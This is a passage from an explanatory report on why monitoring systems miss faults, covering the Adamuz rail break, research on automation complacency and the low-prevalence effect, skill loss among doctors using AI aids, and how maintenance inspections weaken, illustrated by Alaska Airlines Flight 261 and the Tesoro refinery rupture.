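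The two accounts are consistent if they concern different equipment. The signalling has to decide only whether a section is occupied, and the break in the outer rail did not lower the voltage enough to make the section appear occupied, probably because the current flowed around the gap. On lines electrified like this one, one rail usually connects to the masts and to the cables that carry current back to the substations, which gives the signal another path. SAM stores the voltage itself, so the partial drop was recorded at Adif's maintenance centre in Hornachuelos. A person or program that compared that evening's voltages with the previous evening's could have suspected a break.

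Adif disputes this. It told Ara that a change of this size can have several causes and that track circuits exist to locate trains, not to find broken rails. Its president said the police had misread the data, according to Ara's *The president of Adif casts doubt on the Civil Guard's report* (2026). Adif is right that a voltage drop does not prove a break, since a loose connection in the circuit could have the same effect. But the investigators found no similar change on the neighbouring track, which rules out rain or temperature, and the voltage did not recover. An engineer reading the record at midnight could not have known that the rail was broken, but would have had good reason to send someone to look or to slow the next trains.

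Whether Adif should have had a rule for this depends on how often it would have raised a false alarm. Suppose a rule that flags lasting drops in voltage would prevent one disaster like Adamuz every ten years, and that such a disaster costs €100 million. The rule is then worth €10 million a year. If each alert costs €20,000 in delays and staff time, it pays for itself as long as the whole network produces fewer than

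$$\frac{10{,}000{,}000}{20{,}000} = 500$$

alerts a year, or about ten a week. These costs are invented, and one accident is a weak basis for a rate of one in ten years. Still, the sum identifies the missing number, which is how many lasting drops of this kind SAM records in a year when no rail is broken. Adif could count them from its own files. "Reliability concerns", the reason the signalling supplier gave for the present set-up, may be a good reason or a bad one depending on that count.

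### What Adif and its supplier knew

The supplier was Thales, whose rail signalling business now belongs to Hitachi. According to the police report described in El Imparcial's *Los investigadores de Adamuz desvelan que el material de la vía era*, Thales knew when Adif hired it to renew the signalling that the system might fail to detect a broken rail, but did not deal with the hazard because the project did not require it to. In April the police had noted that Adif's general specifications call for detection of broken rails, but that Adif did not demand it for this installation. Hitachi's Spanish signalling company says that detection is possible.

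The known hazard would help an injured passenger's claim against Thales. But the police say Adif had known about it since 1992. If that is true, Adif would have learned nothing new from a warning by the supplier.

Diario de Navarra's *Adif sabía que había riesgo "catastrófico" de que el sistema no detectara* (2026) reports a more recent written warning, from 2024, of a "catastrophic" risk that the system would miss broken rails. The word may be less damning than it looks, because in railway risk assessment it normally describes a hazard's severity rather than its likelihood. But a hazard in that category needs a documented decision about what to do, and the signalling still raised no alert when the rail broke.

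Adif has recorded 44 clean breaks on its high-speed lines since 2017. Track circuits found 18 of them (41%), maintenance workers found 17 and train drivers found nine. With so few cases, the true share the circuits catch could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 57%, but even 57% would be poor for a system relied on to find broken rails. An operator that inspected less because it trusted track circuits would have lost some of the checks that found the breaks the circuits missed.

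In early November 2026, AITAT, the transport accident authority that replaced CIAF, made its first recommendation before its final report. It called for measures to detect a broken rail between one train and the next, according to El Español's *La AITAT cree que el choque de Adamuz* (2026). Its experts say that finding the break would "in all probability" have prevented the derailment, and that the limits of track circuits are known but still unsolved. The same kind of break could therefore go unnoticed today.

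### The track before the break

Other recorded signs came from the track. It broke at a weld between a rail made in 1989 and one made in 2023, according to El Español's *Un nuevo informe policial confirma que la vía de Adamuz se rompió* (2026). In April the police had found nothing irregular in the way the rail was welded and installed. By November they had concluded that the weld broke the rules, that the track had an abnormal number of defects and that Adif had received warnings, according to RTVE's *La Guardia Civil señala fallos en la seguridad de la vía* (2026). They could not establish that anyone had inspected the weld, because no measurements of it are on file, according to El Español's *La Guardia Civil no puede acreditar que la soldadura fuera revisada* (2026).

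Diario de Navarra's *La Guardia Civil revela que Adif no hizo controles tras renovar Adamuz* (2026) reports that Adif did no checks after renewing the track because it thought they made no sense. An inspection train had measured the area at 80 km/h, against the protocol, and still recorded anomalies. Trains put less force on the track at 80 km/h than at 200 km/h, so a slow run would tend to make a fault look smaller than it is.

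Adif argues in El Español's *Adif defiende que cumplió la normativa* (2026) that the unevenness in the track was within the limits and did not call for immediate action. That may well be true. Network Rail was also within its own standard when it left a defective rail in place at Porthkerry. The electrical and geometric readings at Adamuz were both within their limits, and apparently no one had the job of looking at them together. An odd voltage on track with a recent weld and a record of defects is more worrying than the same voltage on sound track. A learned model could combine such weak signs well if it had all the records, but it could not have used an inspection of the weld that nobody recorded.

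The court's experts are less certain about the cause than the police are. López-Carrasco (2026), in *Crisis del sistema ferroviario*, lists three explanations from their report: a badly made weld, ground that gave way under the track, and forces from passing trains, created or worsened by a dip in the track. Only the first puts the blame mainly on the welders, while the other two would put more weight on how Adif monitored the track afterwards.

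Judge Cristina Pastor Recover, in Montoro, leads the criminal investigation. In mid-November she gave AITAT permission to measure the wear on the rails, and later that month she received the new police report and AITAT's findings. She was still gathering evidence at the end of November, and no court has ruled on who was responsible. AITAT's findings will not settle that question, because the law forbids technical investigators to assign blame.

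Spain had a second high-speed disaster in 2026, at Urda in the province of Toledo. The two accidents killed 115 people, according to El Español's *La AITAT ya analiza fórmulas para mejorar la seguridad interior* (2026), which would mean 69 deaths at Urda. AITAT is considering both accidents as it looks for ways to make train interiors safer. That work concerns how passengers survive a crash rather than how a railway finds a broken rail, so it gives no reason to count Urda as another case of an ignored warning.

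### How long the warning lasted and who could use it

In all three accidents the system had data that pointed to the fault, but the people who could have stopped the machine did not know about it. The crew of train 32N, the drivers at Adamuz and the pilots of G-WNSR had no access to the readings, even though G-WNSR's were on board.

| | G-WNSR | East Palestine | Adamuz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time between the sign and the accident | Less than a day, with more signs that morning | About 25 minutes from the Salem alert | About 22 hours |
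| Had the reading passed an alert threshold? | Yes | Only the one for a low-priority alert | No |
| Who received it | An engineer, who looked at it | A remote analyst | Nobody, unless someone opened the file |
| Why the machine kept running | The engineer was unsure what the graph meant, then forgot to ask | The procedures did not require a call to the crew | No rule called for a review |

The accidents differ most in how much time there was to act on the recorded sign. If staff had checked the voltages at Adamuz once a day, at a random time, there would have been a 22 / 24 = 92% chance of a check between the drop and the derailment. At East Palestine, the chance would have been about 25 / 1,440, or less than 2%, so that alert needed a person on duty with the authority to call the crew, or a machine that called them directly. On G-WNSR, the overnight review took place as planned but failed.

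Norfolk Southern had an analyst and CHC had an engineer, so "keep a human in the loop" would be poor advice for at least these two operators. They lacked a rule that made the equipment stop, or made someone answer a question, unless a person could explain the reading. Such a rule causes false alarms, which the operators had reasons to avoid. Norfolk Southern would have delayed trains, and Adif would have sent workers out at night to find loose connections. The people who set the trade-off are responsible for it, and in both railway cases they had made their choices well before the night in question. Responsibility is harder to assign for G-WNSR, because Sikorsky's software obscured the warning and CHC's staff did not always use the software as the guide recommended.

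A learned model that compared each track circuit with its neighbours and its own history could probably have picked out the drop at Adamuz, and one that tracked bearings from detector to detector might have raised the priority of the Salem alert. Neither model would have helped unless the operator had also decided who must respond and how fast. A better model would have changed very little for G-WNSR, because the readings had already passed the threshold and two engineers were looking at the graph.

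## Do people keep checking a system that is usually right?

To catch a failure that a monitoring system misses, a technician has to look for faults the system has not reported. The earlier calculations combining track instruments with visual inspections assumed that inspectors miss the same share of faults whether or not an instrument has already checked the equipment. Psychologists have tested that assumption for more than thirty years, mostly with students in simulated cockpits, and more recently with doctors and factory workers who use machine-learning models.

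### The work that automation leaves to people

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation leaves people the work they do worst. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate, and people keep the rest, including noticing when the machine goes wrong. Older experiments had found that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display closely for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. The usual answer is an automatic alarm, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working, and people who have seen it work acceptably for a long time will not watch it closely.

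A company that installs a computer because it makes better decisions than its staff, and then asks the staff to check those decisions, gives them what Bainbridge called an impossible task. Skills also fade without use. The first people to supervise an automated plant rely on skills they gained by running it by hand, and their successors will never have those skills. The most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may therefore need the most spending on training.

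Bainbridge drew on other people's studies and wrote mainly about control rooms, where staff may have only seconds to respond. A mechanic can take an hour to examine a bearing. But a bearing that a model rates as healthy may never reach the bench, so the mechanic's skill helps only if they decide to look.

### Catching what the computer missed

Ten years later, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, measured how well people supervise a computer that makes mistakes. Forty people took part in two experiments on a simple flight simulator. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, described the procedure of what appears to be the first experiment, with 24 adults aged 19 to 43.

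Each participant did three jobs at once. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pumped fuel between tanks, and watched four gauges. Sixteen times every ten minutes, the pointer on one gauge shifted away from its normal position. The computer usually detected the shift, turned on a red light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on and the participant had ten seconds to press the right key. The researchers told participants to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, but warned them that the computer was not completely reliable and that they had to catch the faults it missed.

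For half the participants, the computer caught a constant share of malfunctions, either 14 of every 16 (87.5%) or 9 of every 16 (56.25%). For the other half, it switched between those two rates every ten minutes.

Over the two hours, people whose computer varied in reliability caught about 82% of the malfunctions it missed, while people whose computer had constant reliability caught about 33%. The groups began at a similar level, and the gap was statistically significant from the second ten minutes onwards. In the last 20 minutes, the computer stopped detecting malfunctions. The constant-reliability group then improved but never caught up.

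The effect depended on participants having other work to do. In the second experiment, participants had only the gauges to watch, and they were very efficient at catching malfunctions the computer missed, however reliable it was.

The difference between these rates greatly affects how many malfunctions the pair misses. If the computer misses 12.5% of malfunctions and the person catches 82% of those, then $0.125 \times 0.18 \approx 2.3\%$ get past both. If the person catches only 33%, then $0.125 \times 0.67 \approx 8.4\%$ get past both. If a company took the 82% rate from an inspector's past record, then gave that inspector a computer with constant reliability and two other jobs, it would let through nearly four times as many faults as it expected.

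The experiment differed greatly from work in a maintenance hangar. Participants had ten seconds to respond, and a late response endangered no one. Even at its most reliable, the computer missed something every five minutes, whereas a mechanic may see one true failure in a career. Rarer misses probably make people less watchful. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) had the computer fail once in a 30-minute session. Among people doing all three jobs, more noticed the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than when it came in the last ten. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, concluded that both experts and beginners become complacent and that simple practice does not cure this.

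A mechanic who sees only one true failure in a career also learns very little about how often the system misses. If it misses one failure in ten, nine out of ten such mechanics will see it give a warning and the tenth will see it miss, but none of them will have any reason to guess that the miss rate is 10%.

### Reliance and compliance

Joachim Meyer, who studies how people respond to warnings, separated two kinds of trust in an alarm. Reliance is doing nothing because the system gives no warning, and compliance is acting because it gives one. In theory, missed failures should make people rely on the system less, and false alarms should make them comply less.

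Maintenance staff get much more evidence about false warnings than about missed failures. Of the 10,000 weekly bearing records from earlier, 10 come just before a failure. If a system flags 9 of those and 100 records from sound bearings, its warnings are correct 9 times in 109, or about 8%. When it gives no warning, it is correct 9,890 times in 9,891, or 99.99%, barely above the 99.9% for a system that never warns. Staff will learn within weeks that most warnings are false, but they could work for years without learning whether the system misses one failure in ten or all of them.

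Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, compared false alarms and misses directly. Thirty-two students at the University of Illinois tracked a moving target with a joystick while checking whether a gauge had left an acceptable range, which changed from trial to trial. The gauge left its range, which counted as a failure, in 40 of the 80 scored trials. One group of eight had no help. A second group heard a spoken alert that was always right. A third had an aid that caught all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms, and a fourth had one that gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Each imperfect aid was therefore right in 60% of trials.

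| | No aid | Perfect aid | 32 false alarms | 32 missed failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for telling failures from normal readings (higher is better) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Seconds to respond to a failure that the aid announced | 0.91 (no alert) | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |
| Share of the aid's errors that people accepted | | | 35% | 5% |

People whose aid sometimes missed failures checked the gauge themselves and caught nearly all the failures the aid missed. They still trusted its warnings and responded to them as fast as people with a perfect aid did. The extra checking made their tracking worse.

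The aid that gave false alarms hurt performance more. People using it were slow to respond to correct warnings, accepted about a third of the false ones, and did worse on the gauge than people with no aid. Their tracking suffered even when the aid was silent, although they had been told it never missed a failure and so had no reason to look at the gauge. Dixon and colleagues noted a similar eye-tracking result in Wickens, Dixon and colleagues' *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, where pilots of simulated drones looked more at the raw data when an aid gave many false alarms.

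False alarms have mixed effects on missed failures. They make staff slower to believe correct warnings, which can lead a technician to reject an alert about a real fault. But they may also make staff check the raw readings more often, which could catch a fault that the system did not report.

The 5% in the table should not reassure anyone about maintenance, because the researchers told participants in advance which kind of error their aid made, and the aid missed four failures out of five. No airline would knowingly buy such a system, and staff who had a poor one would not know it was poor. A mechanic who opens the housing and finds a sound bearing knows the alarm was false, but a miss may come to light months later or never.

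Professionals sometimes keep responding to an alarm that is often wrong. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 real-world warnings that two aircraft were getting too close, nearly half of which were false. Controllers at centres with more false alarms ignored more warnings, but there was no evidence that they ignored true ones or responded to them later. Controllers could see the aircraft on their screens and had often begun to separate them before the warning came. A technician who receives a risk score for a bearing inside a sealed housing cannot look at the bearing to check the score.

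### False alerts in aircraft maintenance

False alarms are a worry in the industry. In October 2026, Aviation Week's *False Alerts Test Trust In Predictive Maintenance Systems* described repair companies changing their strategies to balance accuracy against risk. Boeing engineers Sindewald and colleagues warn that a company that never retires old alerts may cause fatigue and distrust among the staff who receive them.

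One example is the 737 MAX cooling-air valve, whose redesign made the original alerts useless. Boeing is switching off those alerts for airlines that report having fitted the new version. Modifying so many valves has taken years and is still going on. An airline that has fitted the new valve but not told Boeing could therefore still receive warnings about a fault its valves no longer have.

The same engineers advise a "burn-in" period for each new alert, because staff take time to get used to it and may not act on it at first. During this period, the engineers would compare the number of alerts with the number they expected, to catch any that fire far too often or too seldom. Judging an alert by how often staff accept it will also push makers to reduce false alarms. Fewer false alarms may improve compliance, but the easiest way to reduce them is to raise the alert threshold, which causes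 more misses.

### Rare faults are harder to see

People miss rare things even when no machine is involved. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools in artificial images of packed luggage. People missed about 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and about 30% when one image in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

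The effect also appears outside the laboratory. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites studies that found it in trained radiologists, US airport security officers and drivers looking for hazards. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when they appear in 10% of images or fewer. It also gives miss rates of up to 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, although rarity is unlikely to be the only reason for the 95% figure.

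Researchers disagree about why people miss targets more often when the targets are rare. People who answer "nothing there" hundreds of times begin to give that answer faster, and sometimes press the key before they have finished looking, as *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* explains. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, let people correct their last answer, and most of the effect disappeared. In later experiments, people still missed some kinds of rare target even when they could correct themselves. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 members of the public with targets in either 10% or 50% of images, and attributed most of the misses to wandering attention.

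Mechanics don't sign off a gearbox by reflex, so wandering attention is a more worrying explanation than hasty answers, since it could also affect slow work. Breast screening is a closer comparison with maintenance than luggage images, because the image stays on the screen until the expert decides to move on, much as a bearing stays on the bench. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened. But a radiologist still finds several cancers a year, while a mechanic may inspect one kind of bearing for decades without finding a failing one.

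A monitoring system changes how often inspectors come across faults. In the bearing example, 0.1% of all records came just before a failure. Among the bearings that the system flags, 8% are about to fail, so a mechanic who opens those will find faults about 80 times as often as before and should be better at spotting them. Among the bearings it does not flag, only about 0.01% are about to fail, a tenth of the original rate. The experiments suggest that inspectors who still check those bearings will miss a larger share of the faults because they are rarer. The laboratory studies rarely test rates below 1%, so nobody can say how much larger.

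### When checking less is reasonable

Neville Moray, an engineering psychologist, objected that failing to notice a machine's mistake does not prove complacency. In *Monitoring, Complacency, Scepticism and Eutactic Behaviour* (2003), he argued that researchers must work out how often a sensible person would check and show that people check less often. This report applies the same standard by defining automation complacency as checking a system less than its real error rate warrants. A person with several jobs should spend less time on the one that a reliable computer is already doing.

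In the bearing example, a bearing that the system has not flagged has about a 1 in 9,891 chance of failing. A failure costs $10 million, so the expected loss is about $1,010. Opening the housing costs $2,000, and the mechanic is therefore right to leave it closed. But looking at the vibration graph might cost only $20 of somebody's time, which is worthwhile if it has more than a 2% chance of revealing a fault if there is one.

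If the system misses three failures in ten instead of one, the expected loss on a bearing it has not flagged rises to about $3,030, and opening the housing is worthwhile. Leaving it closed, which was sensible at the lower miss rate, is then complacent. But mechanics cannot be blamed for failing to adjust to a miss rate that their employer does not know.

Moray's objection weakens the 1993 result but does not overturn it. The researchers had told participants to concentrate on the other two jobs, so they were partly following instructions. But if people had been adjusting their attention sensibly, those whose computer missed seven of 16 malfunctions should have watched the gauges more closely than those whose computer missed two. They did not catch a significantly larger share of the malfunctions their computer missed. Each of these two groups had only about six people, so the study could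 have failed to detect a real difference, but it found no sign that people matched their checking to the computer's error rate.

Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, write of "apparent" over-reliance because there are many reasons why people can fail to respond to a fault that the computer did not flag. A company that treats all of these as misplaced trust may choose a training course that fixes none of them. For example, a mechanic may trust a system as much as it deserves and still overlook a crack because the system has changed the order in which they look at things.

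### Experts with computer advice

Two breast-screening experiments closely resemble the case of a missed failure, because experts examined X-rays on which the software had made a mistake. In *Effects of Incorrect Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) Output on Human Decision-Making in Mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues gave 20 readers 60 sets of breast X-rays with the software's markings. Half the sets showed cancer, and the researchers deliberately chose many cancers that the software had got wrong. Another 19 readers saw the same X-rays without the software and found more of the cancers. The gap was widest for the cancers that the software had failed to mark correctly.

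In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. When the rating was right, radiologists at every level of experience were correct about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to about 20% among the least experienced and about 45% among the most experienced.

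The systems in both studies made far more errors than a good system would. People who know a system is nearly always right might defer to it even more, so the high error rate probably does not exaggerate the effect. The doctors also knew they were in an experiment and that no patient depended on them. The second study mostly tests whether people follow wrong advice, which is closer to a false alarm than to a missed warning.

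There appear to be few comparable experiments with maintenance technicians. The nearest is in *Explainable AI Improves Task Performance in Human–AI Collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), where workers at an electronics factory judged images of products for defects 9,600 times with help from a learned model. Some saw only the model's score. Others also saw a heat map marking the parts of the image the score was based on, and they performed 7.7 percentage points better. In a second experiment, radiologists judging chest X-rays did 4.7 points better with heat maps. The heat map let people compare the basis for the model's score with what they could see.

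That is good evidence for cameras that inspect rails or aircraft skins, but weaker evidence for systems that monitor bearings. If the model finds nothing, a heat map of its reasoning may have nothing to highlight.

### Does skill fade?

People who check less may also become worse at checking. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for growths in the bowel and machine-learning software now marks suspicious spots on the screen. In 20 randomised trials, doctors with this software found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 8.1 percentage points more patients.

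In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it in late 2021. Once the centres had the software, they switched it on or off according to the date. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had about 28 years' experience on average. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it in the three months after.

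Something else that changed in those months could have caused the fall of six percentage points. The later patients were slightly younger, which tends to lower the rate, but more of them were men, which tends to raise it. The researchers adjusted for age and sex and still found a fall. The number of advanced adenomas per patient did not change, so the doctors seem to have missed mostly less serious growths. The study was short and not randomised, and it had no group of doctors who never used the software.

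A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after losing access to it. The researchers counted the patients in whom a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

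| | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting level. For the experienced doctors, the data are compatible with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. A small loss of skill is therefore possible, but a loss as large as the Polish one is unlikely.

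The two studies differ in ways that might explain the results. The Polish doctors used the software on some days and not on others, while the Norwegians stopped using it completely. A doctor who expects to have the software again tomorrow may pay less attention today without having lost any skill. The studies also used different software and counted different things. Mori took part in both, so rivalry between research groups is an unlikely explanation.

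Training with the software may even help. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six doctors, and those who had trained with the software later did better in their own colonoscopies. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of clinicians' use of AI, found only the Polish study in its search for direct evidence of skill loss. Together with the Norwegian trial, this evidence leaves the question of skill loss open, even among doctors.

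The result is harder still to apply to mechanics, because these doctors found a growth in roughly a quarter of their patients and so had constant practice and frequent feedback. A mechanic who rarely sees a failing bearing has less skill to lose and fewer chances to maintain it. The more immediate danger may be the one Bainbridge described, that mechanics who start work after the model is introduced never learn what a failing bearing looks like. If the company also cuts inspections, mechanics lose that practice altogether.

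### Remedies that researchers have tried

One remedy is to plant known faults, which makes faults less rare and shows who is still looking. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group tried seven ways to stop people from missing more targets when targets are rare, including working in pairs and forcing people to answer more slowly. Only short periods in which targets were common, with feedback on each answer, helped people find more of the rare ones, and they also increased false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting images known to contain a cancer was no better than having two people read each image.

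For a maintenance department, the bursts are the more promising result. A workshop could give inspectors a tray of bearings with known defects before a shift and tell them which ones they missed. The extra false alarms would be acceptable if each one required only a second look. Planting faults in the monitoring system itself is riskier. Bainbridge warned that people will stop trusting a computer if a company makes it fail on purpose to keep them alert.

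Another approach is to let people experience the system's failures in training. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, had 24 people run a simulated process plant with a computer that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen it fail during training checked more of the evidence behind its later diagnoses, but still not everything they should have. This fits the 1993 finding that people stayed alert when their computer varied in reliability. The 2010 review, however, concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent a related problem, automation bias, which is the tendency to follow a computer's wrong advice or overlook what it fails to report.

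People also monitor an automated system better after doing its task themselves for a while, at least in simulators. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, used the same three jobs as in 1993 and had people watch the gauges without the computer for ten minutes in the middle of the experiment. Afterwards they caught significantly more of the computer's misses than people who had never taken over. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes the benefit of such breaks as well established. Maintenance staff could similarly assess a few machines by hand each month before they see the forecast. That would take more than ten minutes, and nobody seems to have tested whether the effect lasts from one month to the next.

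Explanations help less reliably than the factory heat maps suggest. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, tested them on tasks such as judging whether a review was positive, with an AI about as accurate as the participants. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. The factory workers could compare the heat map with the product in front of them, but people who read an argument for a wrong answer may have nothing to compare it with. Most mechanics would probably have similar trouble checking a list of the sensor readings behind a bearing's risk score.

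In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tried to make some participants think before relying on an AI. These participants had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's, wait for it, or ask for it. They accepted fewer wrong answers than those who only received explanations, but they liked these designs least. A busy maintenance department would probably drop such designs unless someone required them.

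Displaying the model's confidence is the most direct remedy for relying too much on a lack of alerts, because people see a number where they would otherwise see nothing. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), people predicted strangers' incomes with a model's help. When they could see the model's confidence, they followed it more when its confidence was high and less when it was low. Their final answers were no more accurate, because they had too little knowledge that the model lacked. A mechanic who has heard the gearbox or seen the oil does have such knowledge, and could use a displayed risk of 0.9% on a bearing that would otherwise raise no alert. The number will not help with a fault that was missing from the training data, since the model may then give high confidence that the bearing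 is sound.

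## Do inspections weaken once a forecast is relied on?

Even an attentive mechanic can examine only what the company gives them time and permission to open. Managers set inspection intervals, hire inspectors and decide which records to keep, and they may change all of these once they trust a forecast. Inspections could then weaken in small steps, each of which looks reasonable, until nobody would notice if the forecast were wrong.

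### Four ways to stop looking

The most common step is to lengthen the interval between inspections because recent ones found nothing, and this is often right. Stanley Nowlan and Howard Heap of United Airlines reported in *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (1978) that the airline spent over four million hours of labour on major structural inspections of its DC-8s before reaching a 20,000-hour interval, but only about 66,000 to reach the same interval on the much larger Boeing 747. But finding nothing doesn't rule out faults. If mechanics have opened 100 gearboxes and found no fault, as many as 3% of gearboxes could still have one. With a longer interval, a fault can also appear and cause a failure between inspections. If a crack is visible for 600 hours before the part fails, a check every 500 hours always falls within that time, but a check every 1,000 hours does so in only 60% of cases.

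Companies also cut inspection staff and time. The savings appear in the next budget, but nobody can point to the failure that a cancelled inspection would have prevented. The cuts are hard to reverse because a company has to hire and train people before it can restore the inspections.

Staff may also use the forecast to decide which equipment not to inspect. That is the purpose of predictive maintenance, and it works as long as the forecast is right about the equipment they skip.

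When staff open only what the system flags, the company stops discovering misses. Suppose mechanics find 50 faults in bearings that the system flagged, and nobody knows of a fault in any other bearing. The share of faults that the system caught is

$$\frac{50}{50 + m},$$

where $m$ is the number it missed. The company knows of no misses, so it puts $m$ at zero and gets 100%. If the system really flags half of all faults, there were 100 faults and 50 are still in service. If it flags one in ten, there were 500 and 450 are still in service. The company's records are identical in all three cases.

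Some missed faults come to light when the equipment fails, but many do not, because workshops replace the part for other reasons, companies retire the machine, or people blame the failure on something else. Suppose the system catches 50 of 100 faults, and one in 20 of those it misses leads to a failure that somebody traces to the fault. The company then learns of two or three misses and calculates that its system catches about 95% of faults, when the true figure is 50%.

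A learned model can make this worse because retraining can reinforce its errors, which doesn't happen with a fixed threshold. Engineers who retrain the model on maintenance records will usually label a bearing healthy if nobody found a fault in it. Faulty bearings that the model passed then become examples of healthy ones in the next round of training, so the model learns to repeat its misses.

Three accident investigations show parts of this process. None of them involved machine learning.

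### A jackscrew checked every 30 months

On 31 January 2000, Alaska Airlines Flight 261, an MD-83 airliner, crashed into the Pacific off California, killing all 88 people on board. The pilots had lost control of the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail that keeps the aircraft level. A motor tilts it by turning a steel screw, the jackscrew, inside a softer bronze nut. Grease protects the nut's threads from wear, and on this aircraft the threads had worn so thin that they sheared off.

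Two maintenance tasks protected the nut, and Alaska had lengthened the intervals for both. Mechanics lubricated the assembly every 700 flight hours in 1985 but only every eight months, or about 2,550 hours, by 1996, according to Situation Room, a website that summarises accident reports. They also measured the "end play", which is how loosely the nut fits the screw. The interval for this check grew from 5,000 flight hours in 1985 to 30 months, or about 9,550 hours, in 1996, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Loss of Control and Impact with Pacific Ocean, Alaska Airlines Flight 261* (2003). The check was part of a larger package of work, so its interval grew whenever the airline extended the interval for the package.

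The longer lubrication interval made a missed greasing more serious, because the nut would go 5,100 hours without fresh grease instead of 1,400. Situation Room dates the last recorded lubrication to September 1999 and describes it as missed or inadequate. The FAA's *McDonnell Douglas MD-83*, a review of the accident, adds that dry residue had blocked the passage that carries grease to the threads.

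The end play check should have caught the result. An airline has to replace the nut once the end play exceeds 0.040 inches, and a new one has less than 0.010, according to the trade magazine AVM. In September 1997, mechanics in Oakland measured 0.040 on this aircraft, then measured again, got 0.033 and returned it to service. The manufacturer expected the nut to wear by about 0.001 inches per 1,000 flight hours. At that rate, the end play would have reached

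$$0.033 + 9.55 \times 0.001 \approx 0.043$$

inches by the next check, so the interval was too long for this nut even if nothing went wrong. With a 5,000-hour interval, it would have reached 0.038. In fact, the investigators calculated that the nut wore about 12 times as fast as expected. At the rate the airline flew its aircraft, a 5,000-hour interval would have brought another check around the beginning of 1999, a year before the crash. By then the end play would have been more than twice the limit.

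The safety board named both extensions, and the FAA's approval of them, as contributing factors. It said the longer check interval let the wear "progress to failure without the opportunity for detection". The Seattle Times' *NTSB blames Alaska, FAA in Flight 261 crash* (2002) reports that the board found the FAA had allowed the extensions without good reason and that its oversight of the airline had been deficient for at least several years. So the FAA's oversight had weakened as the airline checked the jackscrew less often.

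Alaska had no monitoring system for its staff to trust too much. Its forecast was the interval, which assumed that the nut wore slowly and that mechanics had greased it. The accident is therefore good evidence of what lengthening an interval can do, but not of why companies do it. Other misses came to light after the crash, when the FAA ordered every operator of the type to inspect its jackscrews. AVM reports that two more aircraft, both Alaska's, had severely worn nuts.

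### A curve built from known damage

On 2 April 2010, a heat exchanger ruptured at the Tesoro refinery in Anacortes, Washington, as workers were restarting a neighbouring bank of exchangers. The explosion and fire killed seven people. *Catastrophic Rupture of Heat Exchanger* (2014), by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), traced the rupture to high-temperature hydrogen attack, in which hot hydrogen seeps into steel and reacts with its carbon to form methane. The methane cannot escape, so its pressure opens tiny fissures, which join up into cracks.

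Refineries predict this damage with the Nelson curves, a chart published by the American Petroleum Institute. It plots temperature against hydrogen pressure, with a curve for each type of steel, and equipment that operates below its curve is supposed to be safe. Tesoro concluded that the exchanger, whose steel was nearly 40 years old, was below the curve for carbon steel. The company relied on this as a forecast that the steel was healthy and did not inspect it for hydrogen damage.

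The forecast was wrong for two reasons. First, Tesoro used the exchanger's design temperatures instead of its actual operating temperatures. In its reply to comments on a draft, the CSB maintained that measured temperatures would have shown at least part of the equipment running above the curve, which would probably have led the company to act. Second, the curve was unreliable. The CSB's modelling indicated that hydrogen had damaged steel that operated below it.

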